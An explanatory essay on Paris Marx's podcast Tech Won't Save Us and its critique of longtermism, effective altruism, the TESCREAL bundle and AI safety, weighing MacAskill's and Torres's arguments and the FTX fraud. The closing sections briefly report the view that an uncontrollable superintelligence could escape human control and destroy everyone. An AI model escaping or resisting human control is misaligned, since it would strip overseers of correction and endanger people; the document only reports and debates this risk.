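# Tech Won't Save Us: Paris Marx's podcast and its case against longtermism and AI safety

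## What is Tech Won't Save Us, and where does it stand?

Tech Won't Save Us is a weekly podcast about the technology industry. Paris Marx, a Canadian writer, started it in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, and still hosts it. Its About page describes it as a left-wing show for people who want a different perspective on an industry with so much power over their lives. AI is now one of its main subjects. Marx consistently argues, and several guests agree, that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity suit the companies that build it and draw attention away from the people it already harms.

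New episodes come out on Thursdays. Marx usually interviews one guest for about an hour, typically about the guest's book, investigation or campaign. Episode 356, *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), came out on 26 November 2026 and featured Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and doctoral researcher at Cambridge. The episode notes urge listeners to be sceptical of tech leaders who present AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Most episodes, though, have nothing to do with extinction. The Nation's author page for the host, *Paris Marx* (2023), which is still updated, lists episodes from spring 2026 on nurses as gig workers, SpaceX's stock market listing, chatbots in schools and the safety record of Tesla's Cybertruck. Marx also occasionally makes a series on one subject, such as *Elon Musk Unmasked* or *Data Vampires*, which is about data centers.

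The show depends on its listeners for money. They subscribe through Patreon, a site for paying creators directly, and get a Discord chat, a mention on air and some stickers in return. The episode notes regularly appeal for support on the grounds that venture capitalists don't fund critical analysis of the tech industry. Around the show's third anniversary, Marx promised in *Celebrating Three Years of Tech Won’t Save Us!* to make a series about Elon Musk if 200 new supporters joined in April, and he made it. The show also earns some money from advertising. The notes for an episode of 19 March 2026, which the podcast directory MyPodcastData reproduces in *Explore every episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us*, include a discount code for Surfshark, a VPN company. Marx and the guests often ask who profits from an idea, so it is fair to ask the same about the show, and its funding looks fairly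 innocent.

The Harbinger Media Network and The Nation help to spread the show. Harbinger is a Canadian group of more than 60 progressive podcasts, according to its *Harbinger Showcase ep11*. The Nation is an American left-wing magazine founded in 1865. The Nation (2024) announced the partnership in a press release on 9 January 2024, in which Marx said that tech companies "got off way too easy in the 2010s". The magazine now carries the episodes on its own site, usually soon after their release. It posted Marx's conversation with Salvaggio on 30 November 2026, four days after it first came out.

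### Paris Marx

Marx grew up in St. John's, Newfoundland, and began writing about technology in 2015 on a blog called Radical Urbanist. He wrote a master's thesis in urban geography at McGill University on Silicon Valley's influence on transport, and expanded it into his first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022).

The book's argument has the same structure as Marx's argument about AI. Marx examines the industry's transport plans and criticises Uber and Elon Musk by name. According to the summary by New Books Network, a publisher of author interviews, he traces many of the worst features of car dependence to specific policy decisions, often ones that served capital at the public's expense. If car-dependent cities are the result of people's decisions, nobody has to accept them as inevitable, or accept the next product that a company presents as the future. Readers who find this persuasive will probably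 be at least tempted to apply it to AI.

He has since written for Time, Wired and CBC News, among others, and he publishes a newsletter, *Disconnect*. His second book, *Hyperscale* (2026), is about the giant data centers behind cloud services and AI. Marx's *Speaking* lists events from Dublin to Los Angeles for autumn 2026, and at several of them he shared the bill with people who organise against data centers where they live. So he is openly something of a campaigner as well as an interviewer.

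### Politics, and the Luddites

The show starts from the premise that technology is inseparable from politics. In a mild form this is hard to dispute, since a delivery app sets people's pay and a camera network determines whom the police can watch. The About page adds, roughly, that capitalism's need to control workers and "commercialize everything" limits which technologies get developed. On this view, many useful things never get built because nobody can make money from them, while things that give employers more control over staff easily find investors.

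That argument is incomplete, because companies also make money by selling people things they want and are glad to have. A listener can't use the profit motive alone to decide which products to refuse, and Marx doesn't propose refusing them all. The homepage of Tech Won't Save Us mentions both dismantling "oppressive technologies" and developing technology for the public good. The show draws on the Luddites to tell the two apart.

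The Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, broke into workshops and smashed machines that their employers were using to undercut their wages and their trade. "Luddite" later became an insult for anyone who fears progress. *We should all be Luddites*, published by Brookings, a mainstream Washington think tank, rejects that reading and argues that the Luddites worried about who controlled the machines and what the machines did to people. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has been on Marx's show several times, wrote a sympathetic history of them, *Blood in the Machine*. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), applies the same story to the present, describing bosses who use new technology as leverage to "deskill and destabilize workers". Marx devoted a January 2025 episode, *How to See Tech Like a Luddite*, to the subject, with Jathan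 Sadowski, an academic at Monash University in Australia, as the guest.

Mechanization did leave nearly everyone better off in the end, since cloth became cheap and later generations grew richer, and this is the usual reply. But the weavers and knitters who lost their living had no say in the matter and mostly didn't live to enjoy the gains, so someone can accept this history and still think they had a grievance. The Luddite example can't settle how much future benefit would justify how much present loss, a question central to much of the later argument about AI.

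On 12 March 2026, according to The Nation's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology* (2026), Marx addressed the charge of technophobia directly in an episode with Gita Jackson, a co-founder of the website Aftermath. Jackson's essay for Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, responds at length to a blog post which claimed that the left was "missing out on AI". Jackson's first complaint is that the post treats generative AI (systems such as chatbots, which produce text or images) as the only technology that counts, when leftists are very keen on high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. Jackson sees the real division as between businesses, which push AI on their staff and customers, and workers, who mostly don't want it. Ride-hailing companies once promised a future with less work, but Jackson sees people working more. Jackson asks who benefits from any technology, and answers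 that AI benefits the people making money from it.

Jackson says that language models can't reason and offers as proof that they miscount the letters in "strawberry", but that complaint applies to older models. The argument about exploitation doesn't need this claim and may well be stronger without it, because a machine that can do the job gives an employer more leverage over the person who does it now. Jackson also says flatly that AI has improved life for nobody except those who stand to get rich. Many of AI's millions of users would disagree, and the essay supports the claim mainly with Jackson's own experience in a shrinking trade.

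Marx's positive programme involves a lot of technology. In Politechs' *Alternatives* (2026), a September interview, he set out a model of computing that would serve the public instead of the shareholders of a few American companies. The hosts' notes describe a whole new "technical stack" to replace US products. Marx is much less favourable to generative AI. According to the notes for the episode *The Left Doesn’t Hate Technology*, the left's hatred of AI is justified, so the title doesn't imply neutrality about AI.

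### Peers, guests and reception

Several podcasts cover similar subjects. Sadowski co-hosts *This Machine Kills*, which is closest to Marx's show in its interest in capitalism and the Luddites. Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, hosts *Better Offline* and spends much of it on whether AI makes financial sense. On *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticize the promotion of AI and dismiss people who worry about extinction. The notes to the show's November episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) accuse leading Democrats of growing close to the tech industry and to "'AI safety' grifters".

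These hosts know one another. Sadowski returned to Marx's show in May 2026 to talk about prediction markets. PodM8's *Tech Won't Save Us* lists Zitron as a guest in March 2024. He returned in November 2026, a week before Salvaggio, to discuss the chip maker Nvidia. Bender has been a guest, and Hanna appeared with Marx at a bookshop event in Oakland in November 2026. Other regulars are the journalists Merchant, Jacob Silverman, Edward Ongweso Jr. and Karl Bode, who writes on consumer rights. The Nation also names the author Naomi Klein and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among earlier guests.

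Guests who would defend the industry, or defend those who fear a catastrophe, are much rarer. Between June and September 2024, Marx talked to reporters, academics, union members and two former Google engineers who were campaigning against the company's work with Israel. The guest closest to the AI business was Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who discussed AI's environmental impact. Many good interview shows work this way, but listeners hear the case against longtermists and AI safety researchers only from their critics and have to look elsewhere for the objections.

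Reviewers have mostly liked the show. Its About page quotes Mashable, which called it a "healthy counter dose to the nauseating tech utopia idealism" around Silicon Valley. The New York Times put it on a June 2023 list of podcasts about AI, and the show's homepage quotes the paper's view that its "measured coverage might prove reassuring" to anyone alarmed by predictions of vanishing jobs. The show chose both quotes to promote itself, but two notices from elsewhere are also favorable. Podcast Review's *The 7 Best Technology Podcasts* complains that tech podcasts seldom question the industry's larger aims, and recommends Marx to anyone who wonders why tech companies have borrowed the vocabulary of social justice. Strange Matters' *Can Technology Save Us?*, an essay in a left-wing magazine, mentions the show in a passage on techno-pessimism, but calls it a "fairly serious examination" of the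 injustices that the industry leaves in its shadow.

The size of the podcast's audience is harder to establish. AdvertiseCast's *Tech Won't Save Us*, a sales page for advertisers, lists 18,000 downloads per episode. The page is undated and mentions only Marx's first book, so the figure is probably a few years old. It also comes from a company selling advertising, and it counts downloads, not listeners. If it is roughly right, the audience is respectable but far from huge. According to the About page, listeners include tech workers, academics and journalists, who can pass an argument on to many more people than hear the podcast.

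### The ideas the show argues against

Marx's criticism takes in two philosophical movements and a field of research, and their supporters would describe them rather differently.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. An effective altruist might give a tenth of their income to a charity that hands out malaria nets, because trials show that nets save lives cheaply, or choose a job by the same reasoning. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people could live in it. The two share many members and funders, but a person can accept either without the other, and many effective altruists work only on present-day poverty or the treatment of farm animals. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has attacked longtermism on the show and,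 with Gebru, has since grouped both movements with five others under the acronym TESCREAL.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, for example through a collapse that leaves survivors but from which civilisation never recovers. Longtermists give these risks special weight because of everyone who would never be born. People who aren't longtermists can also object to extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

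Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all mental tasks. AI safety is research and advocacy to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. Some people in the field test new models for dangerous abilities or try to understand how they work internally, and others press governments for rules. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. A typical project might check whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with darker skin, or find out what a company pays the workers who label its training data.

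AI safety and AI ethics, as defined above, are compatible. A company that deceives regulators about its models is a problem for both, and some researchers do both kinds of work. But the two groups have often competed for money and government attention, with a fair amount of hostility. Marx is much closer to AI ethics, though the show seems to emphasize ownership even more than bias or error. For example, making a face recognition system work equally well on everyone would not settle who gets to use it, or on whom.

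## Why does the show reject effective altruism and longtermism?

Marx objects to longtermism on moral and political grounds. He argues that its advocates tell people to neglect the living for the sake of people who may never exist, and that it gives billionaires a respectable reason to keep their money and spend it on space travel. He made both arguments in 2022, when the press was covering longtermism widely. By the end of that year, one of the movement's largest donors was facing fraud charges.

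The show took up the subject on 26 May 2022 in episode 116, *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, with Torres as the guest. According to the episode notes, longtermism gives Silicon Valley billionaires a framework for ignoring humanity's crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonisation. Torres returned on 20 October for episode 138, *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch*. By then William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, had published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers that received much friendly coverage. The notes for episode 138 describe an "ongoing effort to sell" effective altruism and longtermism to the public.

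*Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022) had recently explained what Torres meant by selling. It quotes a 2019 forum post by MacAskill on how to define the word "longtermism". MacAskill thought that long-run outcomes are probably what we should be most concerned about. But he preferred a milder definition, on which longtermists are just particularly concerned that the long run goes well, because policymakers and business leaders would find it attractive. Torres calls this marketing, and it partly was. People who lead with their more modest claim aren't necessarily deceiving anyone, but readers of MacAskill's book might reasonably want to know that he leaned towards a more demanding view.

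### Marx's argument

Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk’s useful philosopher*, put the case in his own words for the New Statesman, a British left-leaning magazine, on 14 November. He begins by agreeing that politicians and companies rarely look past the next election or earnings report. But he denies that longtermism is the remedy, and he reconstructs its reasoning roughly like this:

1. A person living a million years from now matters as much as a person alive today.
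2. Trillions more people could live in the future than are alive now.
3. Resources are limited, so whatever we spend on one group isn't available for the other.
4. So we may leave many of today's eight billion people to suffer, if that improves the chance that the trillions will exist.

This reasoning is incomplete because Marx hardly asks whether we can make future people's lives go better, though that is probably longtermism's weakest claim. Even if trillions of future people matter enormously, nobody should give anything up for them unless doing so would help. MacAskill's own short version of the case, as Plant (2023) sets it out in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, includes this claim alongside two others, that future people count and that there could be lots of them.

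The longest historical example in MacAskill's book is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Michael Plant, an Oxford philosopher who wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm, finds this hard to believe. He adds that even if the abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, that is disappointingly short for someone who wants to influence the next million. Torres raises a broader version of this worry in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, an interview with Robinson (2023). Torres points out how badly people in the 1950s predicted the 2020s, and concludes that we should work on problems we understand, such as poverty and climate change.

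Longtermists have an answer to this, at least for extinction. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that the effects of some actions fade until they stop mattering. But extinction is permanent, and if humanity survives the next few centuries, it may last a very long time. Anything that changes the odds of extinction therefore has lasting effects, and if future lives are mostly good, nobody needs to forecast life in the year 3000 to see that survival is better. This argument is much less help to someone who wants to shape the values of distant generations, because it's very hard to know how an action today would change those values.

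### The arithmetic

Marx's essay also cites Hilary Greaves and MacAskill's paper as saying that the Milky Way could hold 10^45 (a 1 followed by 45 zeros) digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. Marx calls the idea ludicrous. The figure does appear in the paper, in a table of six scenarios. It belongs to the scenario in which civilisation spreads across the galaxy, digital life is possible, and 10^34 lives fit into each century for 10^11 centuries.

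Such numbers worry people because they can make an effect far too small for anyone to detect outweigh the end of poverty. An action's expected value is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up. If 10^45 lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by 10^-18, or one chance in a billion billion, has an expected value of 10^45 × 10^-18 = 10^27 lives. Torres likes to compare sums of this kind with the 1.3 billion people who now live in multidimensional poverty, and did so both with Robinson and on Marx's show, in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. Even if lifting one person out of poverty counted for as much as a whole extra life, 10^27 would be larger by a factor of nearly a billion billion.

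But we get 10^45 only if nearly everything goes right, and the calculation has to include the chance of that too. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for the expected number of future people is 10^24. With that number, the same reduction in risk is worth a million lives, far less than ending poverty. Longtermists still face the objection, though, because Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate would be substantially higher than 10^24. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) puts the expected number at around 10^30, which makes the reduction worth a trillion lives, more than ending poverty.

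The comparison is also odd because ending world poverty would cost far more than reducing extinction risk by 10^-18. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a search for the remaining large asteroids would achieve that reduction for about $350. A donor with $350 can't end poverty but could buy malaria nets, and the paper compares the asteroid search with those nets, assuming that they save a life for about $4,000. The table shows how many lives Greaves and MacAskill expect $100 to save or add, for different estimates of the number of future people.

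| What the $100 pays for | If 10^24 future people | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The last column assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and never creates a digital mind, so nobody can dismiss it as science fiction. In that column, nets do much better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparedness, and only AI does better than nets.

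However, the estimate in the AI row is also the least well supported. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. They consider this highly conservative because expert surveys tend to put the risk at 1–10%. The estimate would have to be 4,000 times too high before spending on bed nets did more good.

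If AI is that dangerous, though, the case for AI safety may not depend on future people. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and we count only them, the paper's cautious numbers imply that $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation. That is $12,500 per life, which is more than nets cost per life saved. With a 5% risk, the median answer in one survey of AI researchers, the cost falls to $250 per life, which is far less than nets. So someone could reject everything Marx dislikes about longtermism and still give to AI safety, if they believed the 5% figure and thought the money would work.

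One can also reject the method. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario tends to dominate the total, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely. They acknowledge that their case may depend on taking very small probabilities at face value. Most of us wouldn't organize our lives around a one-in-a-billion-billion chance, however big the prize. But we do wear seat belts to guard against the small chance of a crash, and it's hard to say where a chance becomes too small to act on.

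### What MacAskill's book says

Marx presents MacAskill as believing that a life today and a life a million years from now are morally equivalent. This is close to MacAskill's view, and Marx quotes him as writing that people not yet born "count for no less, morally, than the present generation". But Marx leaves out that MacAskill's book also says the interests of present and future people needn't always get equal weight, for instance because we owe something special to those close to us.

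Plant objects to the premise for a different reason. A child on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, and we can help or harm that child, but most people of the far future will exist only if we act in certain ways. If they never exist, it isn't clear that anyone has lost anything. Many philosophers think we have moral reasons to make people happy, but that creating happy people is morally neutral. On that view, much of the case for preventing extinction for the sake of future generations fails.

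MacAskill rejects that view and argues for something close to the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of all the wellbeing in it. The total view implies that for any population of extremely happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Eleven trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.1 each have a total of 1.1 trillion, so their world is better on the total view.

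Marx is basically right that MacAskill supports this conclusion. MacAskill is inclined to accept it, and he and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement that a theory can imply it and still be acceptable. Strictly speaking, he holds that an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some low threshold, but Plant considers the difference negligible in practice.

MacAskill does have an argument, which Marx doesn't mention. It starts with a very happy population. If everyone becomes slightly happier and some extra people are added whose lives are modestly good, it's hard to see how that could be worse. Sharing the wellbeing out equally, while raising the total a little, seems like an improvement too. But the population is now larger than the original and has lower average wellbeing, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to the enormous population with lives barely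 worth living. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has to say which step went wrong, which philosophers have been trying to do for decades.

Marx mistakenly treats the conclusion as a plan. He says that it requires us to maximise the number of people so long as they are marginally well off, instead of having fewer people with richer lives. But the conclusion ranks possible worlds, and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to aiming for a crowded, dreary future when a large and happy one is available. MacAskill hopes for a civilisation that is both big and flourishing.

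Marx also makes a more serious accusation, that MacAskill wants those trillions of people to exist "even if that means crises, suffering and mass death in the near-term", but quotes nothing from the book to support it. In the final chapter, MacAskill warns that calculations that seem to justify a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm may be wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. Greaves and MacAskill also base their case on benefits that we can get without net harm in the near future.

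Torres has better evidence, most of it from other longtermists. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs, Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom describing the worst catastrophes in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They also quote Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more.

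Longtermists have complained about Torres's use of quotations. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* points out that the sentence begins "for standard utilitarians", and Bostrom isn't one. That complaint is fair, but some of the quotations are still damaging in context. Another reply, *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but denies that they apply to newer versions of longtermism.

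So Marx has little basis for saying that MacAskill would accept mass death. He has a stronger case when he says that longtermists would leave people to suffer, because that only requires them to spend money elsewhere. A foundation that pays for asteroid detection isn't spending that money on nets, and children will die who would otherwise have lived. (Torres concedes that a number of longtermists do give to the global poor.)

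MacAskill replies that the conflict is smaller than it looks. In his newspaper essay *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), he describes a "remarkable overlap" between what helps people now and what helps posterity. Burning fossil fuels kills millions of people a year through air pollution, so clean energy is good for both, and so is preventing pandemics or nuclear war. The overlap is real, and it makes Marx's picture of a stark choice look overdrawn. But Plant uses the same overlap against MacAskill, who had promised a moral revolution. Plant can't see what is revolutionary about longtermism if longtermists mainly want things that we already have good reason to want. MacAskill can probably reassure Marx's readers only by presenting longtermism as less revolutionary. Greaves and Tarsney more or less accept this in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They write that the standard arguments establish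 a minimal form of longtermism, but they leave open whether anything more sweeping is true.

### Billionaires and philanthropy

Marx's political objection doesn't depend on any of this, because an idea can be useful to the rich whether or not it is true. He notes that Elon Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". He also cites Musk's plans for Mars and Jeff Bezos's hope that a trillion people will live in floating space colonies, and says that longtermism gives such plans "a seemingly moral (and scholarly) makeover".

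This is plausible as an account of Musk, who wanted to settle Mars long before anyone coined the word longtermism and may have been pleased to find philosophers on his side. But his praise for MacAskill's book is weak evidence of what the book recommends. Plant summarizes MacAskill's main proposals as reducing the risk of extinction, strengthening liberal institutions and building up longtermism as a field of research, none of which requires a rocket company.

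Marx's criticism of philanthropy is stronger, though he overstates it. MacAskill argues that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, and that donating to effective nonprofits will do more towards this than giving up plastic. Marx objects that MacAskill leaves out nationalisation and state action. But Marx also says that MacAskill has advocacy nonprofits in mind, and advocacy is a common way to get a state to act. Marx also says that effective altruists want the rich to keep their fortunes untaxed so that they can give some of the money away, but he doesn't name one who has said so.

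Robinson makes a more careful complaint. He says that effective altruists seldom discuss taxing the rich, although a tax on everyone who works on Wall Street would raise far more than persuading a few of them to donate. He blames their method. A donor can count the nets that a donation bought, but someone who joins a political movement can't measure their own contribution, so effective altruists tend to leave movements out of their calculations.

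### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried was the billionaire who best fitted Marx's description, but the New Statesman essay doesn't mention him. It came out three days after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy, so Marx had probably finished it before the news broke.

In April 2024, MacAskill gave the podcaster Spencer Greenberg his account of his dealings with Bankman-Fried (Greenberg (2024), *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*). MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student in Boston and MacAskill was giving talks about careers. They discussed "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street, where MacAskill thinks he may have given away half his income. He later co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency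 trading firm, and then FTX, which was valued at $40 billion by the end of 2021. In 2022, MacAskill became an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, the branch of Bankman-Fried's foundation that worked on existential risk. He also cited Bankman-Fried on podcasts as an example of successful earning to give.

Late that year someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't pay them. More than a million people lost access to their money, in some cases most of their savings. Marx covered the collapse on 22 December in *FTX Goes to Zero* (2022), with Molly White, who runs a website cataloguing crypto disasters. The episode notes list charges from federal prosecutors and two financial regulators and link to Marx's New Statesman essay. Jacob Silverman, a journalist who had co-written a book about crypto, was a guest in October 2023, the month the trial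 opened.

Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues had pleaded guilty by then. The jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court in New York heard his appeal in November 2025.

MacAskill thinks Bankman-Fried did believe in the philosophy, though saying otherwise would help protect it from all this. Bankman-Fried had taken up these ideas as a student, before they were popular or even had a name, and faking his belief would have been "the most wild long con ever".

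If Bankman-Fried was sincere, there is at least one worrying connection between the philosophy and his fraud. Greenberg recalls an interview in which Bankman-Fried said, in effect, that he would bet the whole world if the expected value was slightly positive. Suppose that each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten in a row raise it by about 22%, but the chance that the world survives all ten is roughly one in 840. A person who sees nothing wrong with this is dangerous in charge of other people's savings. The reasoning is also uncomfortably similar to the reasoning that lets a 10^-18 chance outweigh a billion people.

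MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried ever did such a calculation about the fraud. It was a terrible bet by utilitarian standards too, given how many people it was likely to hurt. He cites research by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who studies white-collar crime, which suggests that fraudsters rarely weigh the consequences and mostly drift into fraud without much thought. He does worry that Bankman-Fried's good works made him feel entitled to misbehave, or that Bankman-Fried had stopped paying attention to what could go wrong. MacAskill's own reputation was at stake, so his account needs some caution. He says he saw no signs of fraud, but people who had quit Alameda years earlier had told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless.

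Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on whether future people matter or on the strength of Marx's premises. It does give some support to Marx's complaint about philanthropy. A movement that wanted to protect humanity had let its plans and much of its reputation depend on one rich man whom hardly anyone was supervising. MacAskill had heard that FTX didn't have a board. He told Greenberg that he now assumes effective altruists are about average in integrity, and that he cares more about who is checking on powerful people than about how good they seem. Marx would presumably agree, and would add that the same applies to billionaires who haven't broken the law.

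## Why does it treat AI extinction warnings as part of the problem?

Marx distrusts extinction warnings partly because of who makes them and partly because of the companies they seem to help. Torres made the historical part of this case in episode 198, in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Marx saw that affair as part of a split between people who fear AGI and people who want it as fast as possible, but Torres called the split only a "family dispute".

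### The TESCREAL family

Torres and Gebru's acronym lists seven ideologies in roughly the order in which they appeared. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism. The others are these:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to re-engineer human beings, for example so that we live indefinitely or merge with machines.
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, around 1990. They were strongly libertarian and had Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on their official reading list.
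- Singularitarians expect a "singularity", after which technology will change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045.
- Cosmists want to spread through space and redesign whole galaxies. Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who founded the modern version, also popularised the term AGI.
- Rationalists try to reason better by correcting for known biases and using probability theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning of extinction, founded their website, LessWrong, in about 2009.

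Torres argues that these ideologies form "a single tradition", because they grew out of one another and the same people kept being involved in them. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel came into contact through the Extropians' mailing list. In a later defence of the acronym, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres adds that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and that it helped the AI company DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. One of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, had earlier worked for Goertzel.

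Effective accelerationism (e/acc) came later. It is a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, with markets and not governments in charge. Its leading figures include Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Torres considers it a variant of the same tradition and asked Marx's listeners to imagine a map of ideologies five feet wide. On this map e/acc and longtermism are about an inch apart, and AI ethics, the field of Gebru and Bender, is three feet away. (In Torres's later article the map is six feet wide, and Torres and Gebru are more than five feet from everyone else.)

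Torres says longtermists think AGI might well kill everyone, while accelerationists consider that risk tiny. Longtermists therefore want governments to regulate the most dangerous technologies, because they think markets are bad at preventing global disasters. Accelerationists would let many competing developers keep one another in check.

They also want to maximise different things. Longtermists want more of something morally valuable, such as happiness. Accelerationists prefer to talk about energy. They argue that the universe tends towards disorder, that civilisations hasten this by using energy, and that we should therefore build civilisations that use as much energy as possible. Torres rightly objects that what people ought to do doesn't follow from a fact about physics. Torres also concedes that effective altruists lean slightly left, according to their own surveys, whereas e/acc leans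 well to the right.

The map is accurate about the distant future that these people hope for, but it leaves out what they want to do now. People who hope for the same future can disagree about whether trying to reach it will end in disaster, and that disagreement matters much more than the shared hope to anyone deciding whether to join them. On policy, Verdon, who wants superintelligence soon, and Yudkowsky, who wants all such research shut down, are at opposite ends, and Torres is quite close to Yudkowsky.

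### What a shared origin can prove

Torres told Marx that AI safety "came directly out of the TESCREAL movement". In Torres's account, people in AI safety mainly want to protect a future utopia of digital beings, so the public shouldn't take them for defenders of humanity. Gebru and Torres set out the historical argument in a 2024 paper for the journal First Monday. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper examines how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what drives the people trying to build it. It traces much of their motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

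Even if all of that is right, it doesn't show whether AGI is dangerous. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and all three promoted eugenics. That was appalling, but it doesn't make correlation coefficients wrong. An argument that AI could escape human control should likewise be judged on its premises, whoever thought of it.

Origins matter more when we have to take someone's word for something, or when we are choosing whom to put in charge. Torres has some alarming material for those cases. Yudkowsky has said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He added that we don't face this choice. That caveat would not reassure me if he were designing humanity's successors, but the quotation gives us no reason to doubt that superintelligence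 would kill us.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts part of Torres's account. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would puzzle most people, such as that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan says Torres too often assumes that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, and that whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years.

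Torres replies in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that they never claimed the seven groups were identical. Torres now counts people as TESCREALists only if they want to create a posthuman species, and excludes some effective altruists. This definition is sensible, but it weakens the case against AI safety, because a researcher who just doesn't want everyone to die no longer fits it. Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader on LessWrong guessed that the figure was 5–10% of adults there, and neither offered a survey.

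Other critics come from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, appear on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of Torres's dislike of tech billionaires but argue that each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing. They fear that condemning the whole bundle will discourage the left from thinking about the future at all. Their charge of conspiracy theory seems too harsh, since the friendships, conferences and investments Torres describes are mostly public record. Their point about the progressive wings is better, because it shows that a person can take an idea from this tradition without its politics.

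### Torres's own fear of superintelligence

Torres is more worried about AI than a listener to episode 198 might guess. Their Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI that can outdo us in every important way. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", much as builders destroy ant colonies in the way of a road.

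Torres is more pessimistic about control than Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe that researchers could eventually make superintelligence safe and whose institute has written that never building it would be tragic. Torres sees no reason to think anyone could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and so wants a permanent ban. Torres also suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares would be content for our species to disappear if suitable posthumans replaced it.

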